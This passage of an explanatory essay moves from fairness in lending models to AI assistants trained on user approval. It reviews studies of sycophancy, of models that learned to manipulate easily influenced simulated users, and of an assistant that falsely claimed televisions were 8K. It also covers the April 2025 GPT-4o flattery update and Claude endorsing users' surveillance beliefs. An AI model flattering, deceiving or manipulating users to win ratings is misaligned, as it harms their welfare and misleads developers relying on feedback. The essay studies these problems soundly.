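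The cost can almost vanish over many rounds. In the earlier example, the bank loses 0.5 on average on borrowers who have a 70% chance of repaying. Suppose one repayment raises their chance to 90%, at which the bank earns 0.5 on average, and the bank never lends again to anyone who defaults. The bank then expects to earn 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on them in the second round and 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.315 in the third, so by then it expects to have recovered its loss.

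Jabbari and Wang prove a general version of this for banks that keep lending to everyone whose score should rise on average, as long as those borrowers go on repaying. In their simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than any of the three alternatives, including maximising profit in each round.

The proofs need strong assumptions. In one version, almost all of these borrowers succeed, and each success cuts the chance of failure to a third or less. In the other, every score rises on average after a loan. Jabbari and Wang also assume that the bank never makes a loan that would both lose money and lower the borrower's score on average. Those are the loans that caused the harm in the 2018 model, so a result about patient investment cannot show that over-lending is harmless.

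People who wait for a lending policy to produce equality may not be the ones who benefit from it. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) reports simulations, starting from American credit scores, of lending policies optimised for long-run equality. The two groups' chances of getting a loan eventually became similar, but differed widely for the first 20 rounds.

A little leniency can pay off for a bank after only one round, as described earlier, because borrowers who repay return as safer customers. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues also work out the size of this gain for an applicant at the break-even point, whom the bank can refuse next time after a default. The bank's expected gain in the next round is

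(loss on a default) × (chance of repaying after one success − break-even chance)

In the earlier example, the bank loses 4 on a default and breaks even when a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying. If one success raises that chance from 80% to 90%, the gain is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

This formula does not include the number of points a borrower loses by defaulting. The bank gains just as much whether the borrower loses 15 points or 150, because it can turn the borrower away in either case. Its profits are therefore a poor measure of how borrowers who defaulted are faring. Valdrighi and colleagues followed only one change in scores and left the effects over many rounds to later work.

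### Outcomes the bank never sees

All these policies require the bank to know who would repay, but a bank learns this only about the people it lends to. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a bank checking equal opportunity with data on only its own borrowers will always find perfect equality. In the earlier example, the profit-maximising bank lent to 18 of the 59 people in group A who would repay and to 72 of the 80 in group B. Its repayment records cover only the people it approved, so they show that it approved 18 out of 18 and 72 out of 72.

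The bank can estimate the share of repayers in each group by predicting whether refused applicants would have repaid, but equal prediction errors in the two groups do not cancel out. Suppose the predictions are 10 percentage points too high for refused people in both groups, and the bank refuses 80% of A and 20% of B. It will then overestimate the share of repayers by 8 points in A and 2 points in B, so the gap between the groups will look 6 points smaller than it is.

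Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning method that corrects for such errors and rewards the bank for lending to a wider range of people. They tested it in a simulation where repaying a loan raised an applicant's score by one point, defaulting lowered it by one, and being refused left it unchanged. Three existing methods, which measured fairness only among accepted applicants, left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points between groups in the share of repayers who got loans. Training the bank only for profit left a gap of 38 points. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points, slightly better than a method given everyone's true outcome. It also earned less money, with the bank's balance growing from 1,000 to 1,246, compared with 1,625 for the profit-seeking bank.

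The method worked less well in a simulation of school admissions, where no method brought the gap below the target of 5 points.

The theory behind the method requires that anyone the bank might refuse has had some chance of being accepted. The bank must therefore make some loans that it expects to fail, to learn from them. This does borrowers little harm when a default lowers their score by only one point on a ten-point scale. If a default closed off credit for years, the bank would be learning at serious harm to the people who took those loans.

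### What default and refusal cost

In the main case Liu and colleagues described in 2018, a group's average score falls because the bank lends to too many of its members. They also found cases where a fairness rule makes the bank lend too little. Several of these papers, however, describe the 2018 result as a warning about being denied opportunities. Palit and colleagues write that Liu and colleagues showed fairness rules harming disadvantaged groups "by denying them the very opportunities". Jabbari and Wang write that repeatedly enforcing such rules can lead to "stagnation", although the bank in the 2018 model lends only once.

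This difference matters when one reads the later results. Here is what happens to people in each lending model:

| Model | After repayment | After default | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, simulation | Score rises 75 | Score falls 150 | No change |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, *Delayed Societal Cost*, main settings | Score rises 75 | Score falls 150 | Score falls 50 |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, *Selective Labels* | Score rises 1 | Score falls 1 | No change |
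| Jabbari and Wang | Score rises | Score falls | No change |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises by 17% of the loan | No change | No change in wealth, but the group may apply less |

In Eutopia, a loan cannot make anyone poorer, so lending to everyone is the best policy for borrowers by construction. The simulator cannot produce the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues mainly describe. Palit and colleagues found that equal opportunity did little to stop a gap from growing, though the gap was slightly smaller than under a bank that sought only profit.

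A modest cost of default would change this. The average loan in Eutopia is $30,000, and repaying it brings the borrower about $5,100. The riskiest borrowers default 25% of the time, so they gain 0.75 × $5,100 = $3,825 on average. If a default cost them more than $15,300, about half the value of the loan, lending to them would make them poorer on average, and a bank trying to raise women's wealth would have to turn some women down.

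The cost of refusal matters just as much. Take a person with a 40% chance of repaying, who gains 75 points by doing so. If a default costs D points and a refusal costs R, a loan leaves this person better off than a refusal by

0.4 × 75 − 0.6 × D + R

| Cost of a default | Refusal costs nothing | Refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +30 | +80 |
| 87 points | −22.2 | +27.8 |
| 150 points | −60 | −10 |

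A rule that makes the bank lend to this person helps them in the top row and harms them in the bottom row. In the middle row, the effect depends on how many points the person would lose if refused. If they would lose 50, the rule does less harm than a refusal, because the person loses 22 points on average by getting the loan.

This also limits how far a result about loans applies to other decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues, in the paper on delayed societal cost, give the example of a medical treatment that at worst has no effect, while untreated patients get worse. Treating too many people would then not harm the patients themselves. If a refusal hurts people's prospects more than a failure does, the measure behind equal opportunity can also mislead. An institution could improve its score on that measure by refusing more people, because some of them would become unqualified and no longer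 count as wrongly refused.

*Equal Improvability* (2022) tests how much outcomes depend on how people respond to refusal. In the main model, refused people make an effort to qualify next time. When the researchers assumed that this effort achieved less, they found an example in which three fairness rules, including equal opportunity, pushed the two groups further apart. A rule that aimed to give refused people in both groups the same chance of qualifying later brought the groups closer together.

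### Evidence from outside the models

Most of these findings are either proofs about invented populations or simulations that, like the one from 2018, combine real data with assumed responses. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a tool for simulating long-term fairness, describes such simulations as "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on how closely the simulated environment matches the real one.

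Palit and colleagues point out that a direct experiment to measure long-term harm to a protected group would mean using lending rules expected to fail, which would be unethical and might break fair-lending law.

Some field evidence bears on individual assumptions. The randomised loan experiment described earlier suggests that refusing a loan can harm the applicant, and the student-loan records show that a default can harm the borrower. Neither shows what happens to a whole group when a lender adopts a fairness rule.

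The closest evidence on lasting effects comes from hiring. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied American workplaces that were temporarily subject to federal affirmative action rules. The share of Black employees kept growing after the rules no longer applied. This fits the prediction that a temporary rule can have lasting benefits, though Miller attributes part of the effect to employers getting better at screening applicants, which is not the mechanism in Hu and Chen's model. None of the lending studies above compared its predictions with what happened to borrowers after a real bank adopted such a rule.

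## Does the lending model apply to AI assistants?

The lending model applies only partly to AI assistants. Its outcome curve is relevant because an assistant's agreement, like a bank's lending, could help people up to a point and harm them beyond it. The model's proofs about fairness rules don't apply, because the worry about assistants doesn't involve a rule that links how two groups are treated.

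### Matching the parts

| Lending model | AI assistant |
|---|---|
| The bank | The developer that trains the assistant |
| The share of a group that gets loans | How far the assistant agrees with users or does things for them |
| The change in a borrower's credit score | The change in the user state: whatever an interaction alters in a person and carries forward, such as skills, beliefs, habits, relationships and preferences |
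| The standard at the time of the decision, such as equal lending rates | Immediate approval |

The credit score is the part of the lending model that fits AI assistants least closely. It sums up a borrower's history in one number, but a user's state has no such number, and its parts can move in different directions. For example, someone might finish more work with an assistant but get worse at doing it alone.

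Liu and colleagues also mention advertising, which is closer to an AI assistant's situation than lending is. An advertising agency earns money when people click on its ads, but people may like a product less after seeing an ad that doesn't interest them. If the product is valuable, such as education, interest in it can stand for well-being. A click is an immediate reaction, like a user's approval of an assistant's answer. But the agency only decides whether to show someone an ad, while an assistant can agree with the same person a little or a lot, every day.

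### How assistants differ from banks

In the 2018 paper's main case, the bank lends too much to group A only because a rule links its lending to that group with its lending to group B. An AI assistant could harm someone even if they were its only user, because its developer has trained it to pursue a proxy for what is good for them.

Users can also adapt to an assistant. In a model from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the assistant shifts its advice towards what the user already believes, and users try to correct for the shift. Suppose two users start 4 points apart, and each gives equal weight to the advice and to their own opinion. The assistant shifts the same advice by 3 points towards each user's opinion. If both users expect a shift of 3, they correct for all of it and end up 2 points apart. If they expect a shift of 1, they stay 4 points apart, and if they expect none, the gap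 grows to 5.

Flattery therefore does less harm to people who expect it. But they can correct only for the amount they expect, so an unusually sycophantic assistant will still mislead them. Seeing through flattery also doesn't necessarily break a habit, as the case of Hailey, the anxious patient, showed.

A user who gets bad advice can stop using the assistant, whereas a borrower cannot undo a default. But being able to leave protects users only from harm they notice. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of ratings that were thumbs-up was above average in conversations where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted or judged against their own values, and those conversations often contained signs of regret.

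An assistant can also change the rating itself by persuading the user to feel satisfied, whereas a bank cannot use persuasion to change whether a borrower has repaid. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries works better than urging her to change, so she ends up content but still eats badly.

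Waiting longer before counting the ratings may not help. In another example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first piece of conspiracy content at −100 and each later piece at +100, because by then his views have changed. A system that counts only the first rating does best by not showing him the content, but one that counts three or more scores higher by converting him. A longer horizon does help in other cases. Clickbait gets clicks at first but loses users' trust, so a system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it.

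### The key assumption reversed

The lending model assumes that a bank seeking only profit stops lending before more loans would lower borrowers' scores on average, so it causes no active harm. Users' approval of an AI assistant, however, could keep rising after their later welfare has begun to fall. An assistant that seeks approval would then most resemble the lender described earlier, which loses so little on a default that it over-lends even without a fairness rule.

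Like lending, an AI assistant's agreement may help people up to a point and then harm them. A little agreement often does good, since people who are right benefit from hearing so, and people who are upset may need comfort before they can think clearly. More agreement than that displaces useful criticism, and users may not notice that it is missing. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher than that of other replies. We cannot tell from these ratings at what point agreement starts to do harm.

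An invented formula shows what could follow. Let a be the degree of agreement, from 0 to 1, and let the user's later welfare be

W(a) = 4a − 5a²

Welfare of zero means the person fares as well as they would without the assistant. Welfare rises to 0.8 when a is 0.4, then falls, returning to zero when a is 0.8. A developer who could see this curve would stop at 0.4, but one who sees only approval will aim for the degree of agreement that users rate most highly.

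| Agreement at which approval peaks | Later welfare | Compared with no assistant | Compared with the best assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 better | Equal |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 better | 0.2 worse |
| 0.8 | 0 | Equal | 0.8 worse |
| 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.45 worse | 1.25 worse |

If approval peaks at 0.6, the user is still better off with the assistant than without one, though a less agreeable assistant would be better. If it peaks at 0.9, the user would be better off with no assistant at all. The ratings rise throughout training in both cases, so the developer could not use them to tell the two apart.

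The lending model extends to AI assistants by analogy, without proof. In lending, the outcome curve bends because each new borrower is a worse risk than the last. For an assistant, the bend is an assumption about how more agreement affects the same person. That assumption may not hold for tasks such as coding, where what users approve of is often also good for them later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show what a proof would require. They study a system that optimises some of the things a person values and ignores the rest. One example is a content feed valued for its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can total at most 100.

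Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement first raises the total to a peak of 20, when all four qualities equal 5. It then continues optimising them until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

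Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits some of what a person values will eventually make that person arbitrarily badly off. The things the person values must compete for limited resources, the omitted ones must be able to fall far enough, and gains in one good must not be able to make up indefinitely for losses in another. The system must also increase the proxy as far as possible.

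It is unclear whether assistants meet these conditions. Honesty and pleasantness compete in some replies but not in others, and a developer can stop training early. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and finds conditions under which even a proxy that covers everything people care about can lead to catastrophe.

### Harm compared with what?

An assistant whose degree of agreement is 0.6 helps its user compared with no assistant, but does relative harm compared with the best one. In the basic lending model, a refused applicant's score stays the same, so a borrower's starting score is also the score they would have without the loan. But a user's life keeps changing with or without an assistant, so comparing how they are doing with their starting point can give a different answer from comparing it with how they would be doing without the assistant.

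Imagine an anxious user whose score on a well-being scale falls from 50 to 46 over three months of using an AI assistant. Without the assistant, the score would have fallen to 42, and with a franker assistant, to 49. The user is 4 points worse off than at the start, 4 points better off than without the assistant, and 3 points worse off than with the franker one.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires anyone asking whether an action did harm to first name a default action to compare it with. The default need not be doing nothing, and the definition doesn't specify which one to choose. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default level of welfare, which helps decide whether a bad outcome counts as harm. If that level is 45, the anxious user, whose welfare is 46, has not suffered harm. If it is 48, the assistant may have harmed them, since a franker one would have left them at 49.

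The right comparison depends on the decision. A parent deciding whether a child should use an assistant needs to know how the child would fare without one. A developer choosing between two training methods needs to compare the assistants they produce. For many users, the realistic alternative is a friend, a search engine or a different chatbot. A claim that assistants harm people is incomplete without one of these comparisons.

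### Why a welcome answer can do harm later

A user may approve of an answer because they wrongly predict its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who wants an 8K television when none of the three on offer is 8K. An assistant trained on immediate ratings says that two of them are. The rating depends on what the shopper expects, so the assistant can raise it by raising expectations. In the paper's simulation, with a language model playing the shoppers, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' actual benefit fell below zero, the value of buying nothing. The same thing happens in the invented formula when approval peaks at 0.9.

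People also exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones, according to evidence in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003). Someone who badly wants comfort tonight may therefore overestimate how glad they will be next month that they got it.

Even correct advice can also do harm by changing the user's state. Suppose a reassuring reply makes one evening better by 1 point but feeds a habit of worry that makes every later evening worse by 0.1. After 30 days with one such reply each evening, the user has gained 30 points and lost 43.5. A user who rated each reply by its effect on that evening would still have approved of all 30.

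Finally, a person's present wishes may conflict with their later ones. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares users of online platforms to a party guest who keeps eating crisps while hoping the host will move the bowl. A host who judges by what the guest eats will refill the bowl. In the paper's model, a user's impulsive self sometimes continues to the next item before a more thoughtful self can decide whether to stay on the platform.

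Suppose a user wants to see five items on average, each worth 1.5 points and taking 1 point of time. The visit is worth 2.5 points. Each unwanted item the user views on impulse takes another point of time and adds no value, so one reduces the visit's worth to 1.5 points, two to 0.5, and three to −0.5. A user who foresees a negative value will stop visiting. Someone who measured only the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user quit. But longer visits can also be a good sign. If better content made the user want ten items, a visit with one unwanted item would be worth 4 points.

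Researchers can look for these mechanisms separately. In *Digital Addiction*, a study of about 2,000 American adults, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) offered people temporary incentives to use social media less. The effect persisted after the incentives ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. People also used social media much less when they could limit their own future screen time, which suggests that their present and later wishes conflict. Participants also seemed to make a forecasting error by overlooking how habits form. In *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, a policy brief on the experiment, the same researchers attribute about a third of social media use to addiction. The figure may be quite different for AI assistants.

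The two problems have different remedies. Accurate information would have helped the television shopper, but it will not help someone who already knows they will regret another hour online.

### Users whom the average hides

Average approval can be high even when some groups of users are made worse off. Suppose nine in ten users have the welfare curve given earlier, while the rest, perhaps because they are prone to anxiety, have the curve 2a − 5a². When a is 0.6, most users gain 0.6 and the minority lose 0.6. The average gain is still 0.48, and if the minority enjoy the replies as much as everyone else, the ratings will not reflect their loss.

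Preference training can also neglect a minority that knows what it needs, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. According to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), this training works like a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how many others it beats. In one example, the training gives too little weight to low-income students who care strongly about Pell Grants, US government grants for students in financial need.

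Suppose 80 of 100 students gain 1 point each from an answer that leaves out the grants, while the other 20 lose 10 points each. That answer wins 80% of the comparisons but lowers the students' total by 120 points.

Badly served users may also leave, and the developer then stops receiving their ratings. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models this process. Suppose a system gives wrong answers to 900 users 10% of the time and to another 100 users 40% of the time, and that the same percentages of each group then leave. With 810 and 60 users remaining, the overall error rate falls from 13% to about 12%, although the system has not improved for anyone. A developer who trains on the remaining users' feedback will then receive even less feedback from the smaller group.

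*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that common fairness rules can make this imbalance worse over time, unless they equalise across groups whatever makes people leave. Users who are pleased but worse off are harder to detect, because they stay and keep giving high ratings.

Severe harm may be too rare to affect an average. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, and a severe risk of false beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000.

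### The three links in a full case

Three claims must all be true for approval training to harm users in the way this argument suggests:

1. Training on immediate approval changes how the assistant behaves.
2. That behaviour changes the people who use it.
3. The change leaves them worse off on balance, over a stated horizon and compared with a stated alternative.

Each link needs its own evidence. Training might make an assistant more flattering without affecting users who discount the flattery. An assistant might also change people without harming them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS.

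The argument as a whole is also less certain than any one of its claims. Someone who is 80% sure of the first claim, 70% sure of the second if the first is true, and 60% sure of the third if both are true should be only about 34% sure of all three.

Assistants could also harm people without the first link. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods are not the only cause of the risks they describe. Anderson and colleagues point to usage-based pricing and retention targets, which reward companies when people keep using an assistant. People may also come to rely on an assistant because it is available at any hour, and changing its training would not remove that harm.

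## What does training on immediate approval do to an assistant?

Training on immediate approval can teach an assistant to flatter and mislead people, especially when they cannot check what it tells them. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which customers became more satisfied while the value of their purchases fell. Flattery also has other sources. In three small models whose developers published every stage of training, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began.

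### Early evidence

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested. In the human comparisons that developers use for preference training, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

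*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained directly on the approval of simulated users, some of whom were easy to influence. The models learned to manipulate those users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Spot checks can easily miss this, because at that rate a developer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

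### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including the new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, fresher data, and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report an experiment separating the effects of these changes in either of its two accounts, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

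OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval despite the testers' doubts.

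OpenAI tested the update with users by looking at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. This was much the same kind of evidence it had used in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers help people.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model.

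OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That covers a longer period, but satisfaction is still a proxy for well-being. In the earlier example, Alice was content but still ate badly.

### Rating a forecast or an outcome

The earlier example of the television shopper showed that an assistant can earn a better rating by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues define two values to explain why. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as a television having 8K resolution, and let V(s) be the benefit the user can expect in that state from what they go on to do. Then, in simplified form:

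Foresight value = Σ b(s) V(s)

Hindsight value = Σ p(s) V(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after talking to the assistant, and p(s) is the probability from a separate simulation of the world that ignores what the assistant said. An assistant can raise b(s) by making false claims, but it cannot change p(s).

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and there is a 20% chance that a particular set is 8K. Buying the set is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't. Buying nothing is worth 0.

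| | Honest reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's estimate that the set is 8K | 20% | 90% |
| What the shopper does | Buys nothing | Buys the set |
| Foresight value | 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 |
| Hindsight value | 0 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |

A rating given at the end of the conversation reflects the foresight value, so training on it makes the false reply more likely. Training on a hindsight rating makes that reply less likely. The simulation behind the hindsight rating may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't get a higher rating by raising false hopes.

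Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings become more reliable as the rater sees further ahead. Suppose each step into the future counts γ times as much as the step before, and the benefit at any one step varies by at most R. If the rater sees N steps ahead, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the error is at most 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the user's preferences stay the same, so it doesn't cover Bob, the user described earlier who comes to like conspiracy theories because a system keeps showing them to him.

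### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested this idea on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer who needs a particular feature picks one of three products or buys nothing. The assistant can see each product's price and eight features, though some features are listed as unspecified. The customer has to ask the assistant for this information.

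The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models that Meta had released openly. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared conversations with two shops to judge which gave the more satisfactory service. It judged either straight after the conversations, which Liang and colleagues call RLHF, or after being told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, which they call hindsight simulation. Despite the name RLHF, neither version used human ratings.

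They measured the customer's actual benefit, or utility, separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. One training method first fitted a reward model to the comparisons, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and the other trained the assistant directly on them.

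| Training | Satisfaction straight after the conversation | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings, with a reward model | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, with a reward model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate ratings, directly on comparisons | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight ratings, directly on comparisons | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Their satisfaction was still almost perfect, so a developer who saw only the ratings would have picked the most harmful of the four assistants.

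Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction but lowered actual benefit in the restaurant and course tasks, while training on hindsight ratings raised the benefit. The simulation did not have to be very good, since the average benefit under the reward-model method was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, instead of the model ten times its size.

Hindsight training can discourage only the harm that the rater finds out about. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The rater learned that this dishwasher had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper one did too. A bank has the same problem when it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

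### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with hindsight. Each person had a shopping requirement and could ask about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the assistant, and those who bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

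| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants at first rated the two assistants almost equally, although the one trained on immediate approval left them worse off on average than buying nothing. Their first ratings of that assistant were not significantly correlated with how much they benefited, while their ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant were. How well approval predicts benefit therefore depends partly on how honest the assistant is.

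The experiment is good evidence that people can approve of advice that harms them, and that training on a simulated version of their approval can produce such advice. But the models were small and are now old, and each participant made one imaginary purchase and learned the result within minutes. The harm came from false claims, which a careful judge with the product list could have caught immediately. The experiment didn't change the participants themselves, so we can't tell from it whether hindsight ratings would prevent the slower harm of reassurance that becomes a habit.

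### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues studied whether people outside an experiment approve of potentially harmful conversations. They use the term "disempowerment" for the risks described earlier, such as being left with false beliefs.

The study's conversations with Claude came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the grades checked were within one level of those given by human graders, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

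Severe risks of false belief appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this daily. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since people often don't come back to tell an assistant how things went.

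The false beliefs usually came from the user, and Claude agreed with them. For example, some users suspected they were under surveillance, and Claude told them emphatically that they were right. They then made larger claims, which Claude also endorsed.

The above-average ratings for risky conversations, described earlier, came from a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The ratings are consistent with people approving of being agreed with, but they show only a correlation. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

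Risky conversations can get above-average ratings even when the users in them would prefer a different kind of reply. Suppose distressed users give a thumbs-up to 85% of reassuring replies and 90% of franker ones, while other users give a thumbs-up to 70% of all replies. If nearly all the risky conversations involve distressed users whom Claude reassures, those conversations will be rated above average. But training that compared two replies to the same person would favour frankness, because distressed users prefer it.

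To test a reward model, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then had a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best from larger and larger batches. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The reward model didn't favour such answers, as users appear to, but it didn't discourage them either.

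Among conversations that users rated, the share that were risky also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, and Sharma and colleagues point out that the people who leave ratings may have changed, or may have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

### Sycophancy before preference training

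If approval were the main cause of sycophancy, an assistant should become much more sycophantic during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The developers started with a base model, which only predicts text, then trained it to imitate sample answers, and then trained it on preferences.

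The researchers used three tests. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user argues against it, and the second measures how often it sides with the user's opinion on a disputed question. The third covers social sycophancy, such as validating someone who asks for advice or accepting a doubtful premise. The table averages their results over the three models.

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
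|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Social sycophancy | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3, so the effect seems to depend on how a developer does the training. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during training that rewards answers a program can check.

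These figures may still underestimate the effect of approval. Many of the sample answers came from more advanced AI models that had already been through preference training, so the small models could have picked up sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not trace this influence. They also found that the answers people or AI judges preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. But developers had used 7 to 43 times as many examples for imitation as for preference training.

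*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why researchers disagree about the cause of sycophancy. The paper distinguishes between how far a user's claim moves a model and how strongly the model initially favoured its answer. Suppose a claim moves two models 2 units towards a wrong answer. The model that initially favoured the correct answer by 1 unit will change its answer, and the model that favoured it by 5 units will not. Training after the base stage makes models favour their initial answers more strongly, so they can look less sycophantic even when users' claims move them just as far.

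Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Base models already gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. In Tülu 3, this was most common after imitation training, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it became more common at every stage.

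The two studies seem to conflict over base models, which gave way most often in Yang and colleagues' test. That test used up to four rounds of increasingly detailed argument, and an AI judge marked the written replies. Yao and colleagues used a single short objection and read the model's choice from its probabilities for each option. A base model that doesn't give way after a short objection may still do so after a detailed argument. Both studies found that much of the tendency to give way was present before preference training, at least in small models.

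### What human and AI judges reward

The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people prefer agreement even when it is unjustified. It graded three large collections of human comparisons between AI answers.

People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare models), and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which covers five countries). Much of the preference was for agreeing with true claims, where agreement is the right response.

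When a user made an unjustified moral or personal claim, Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned against it by 2.3. The Chatbot Arena users were choosing what they liked, and the Community Alignment raters were taking part in a study of differing values. Approval therefore depends on who is asked and how, and a developer can change which answers are rewarded by changing either.

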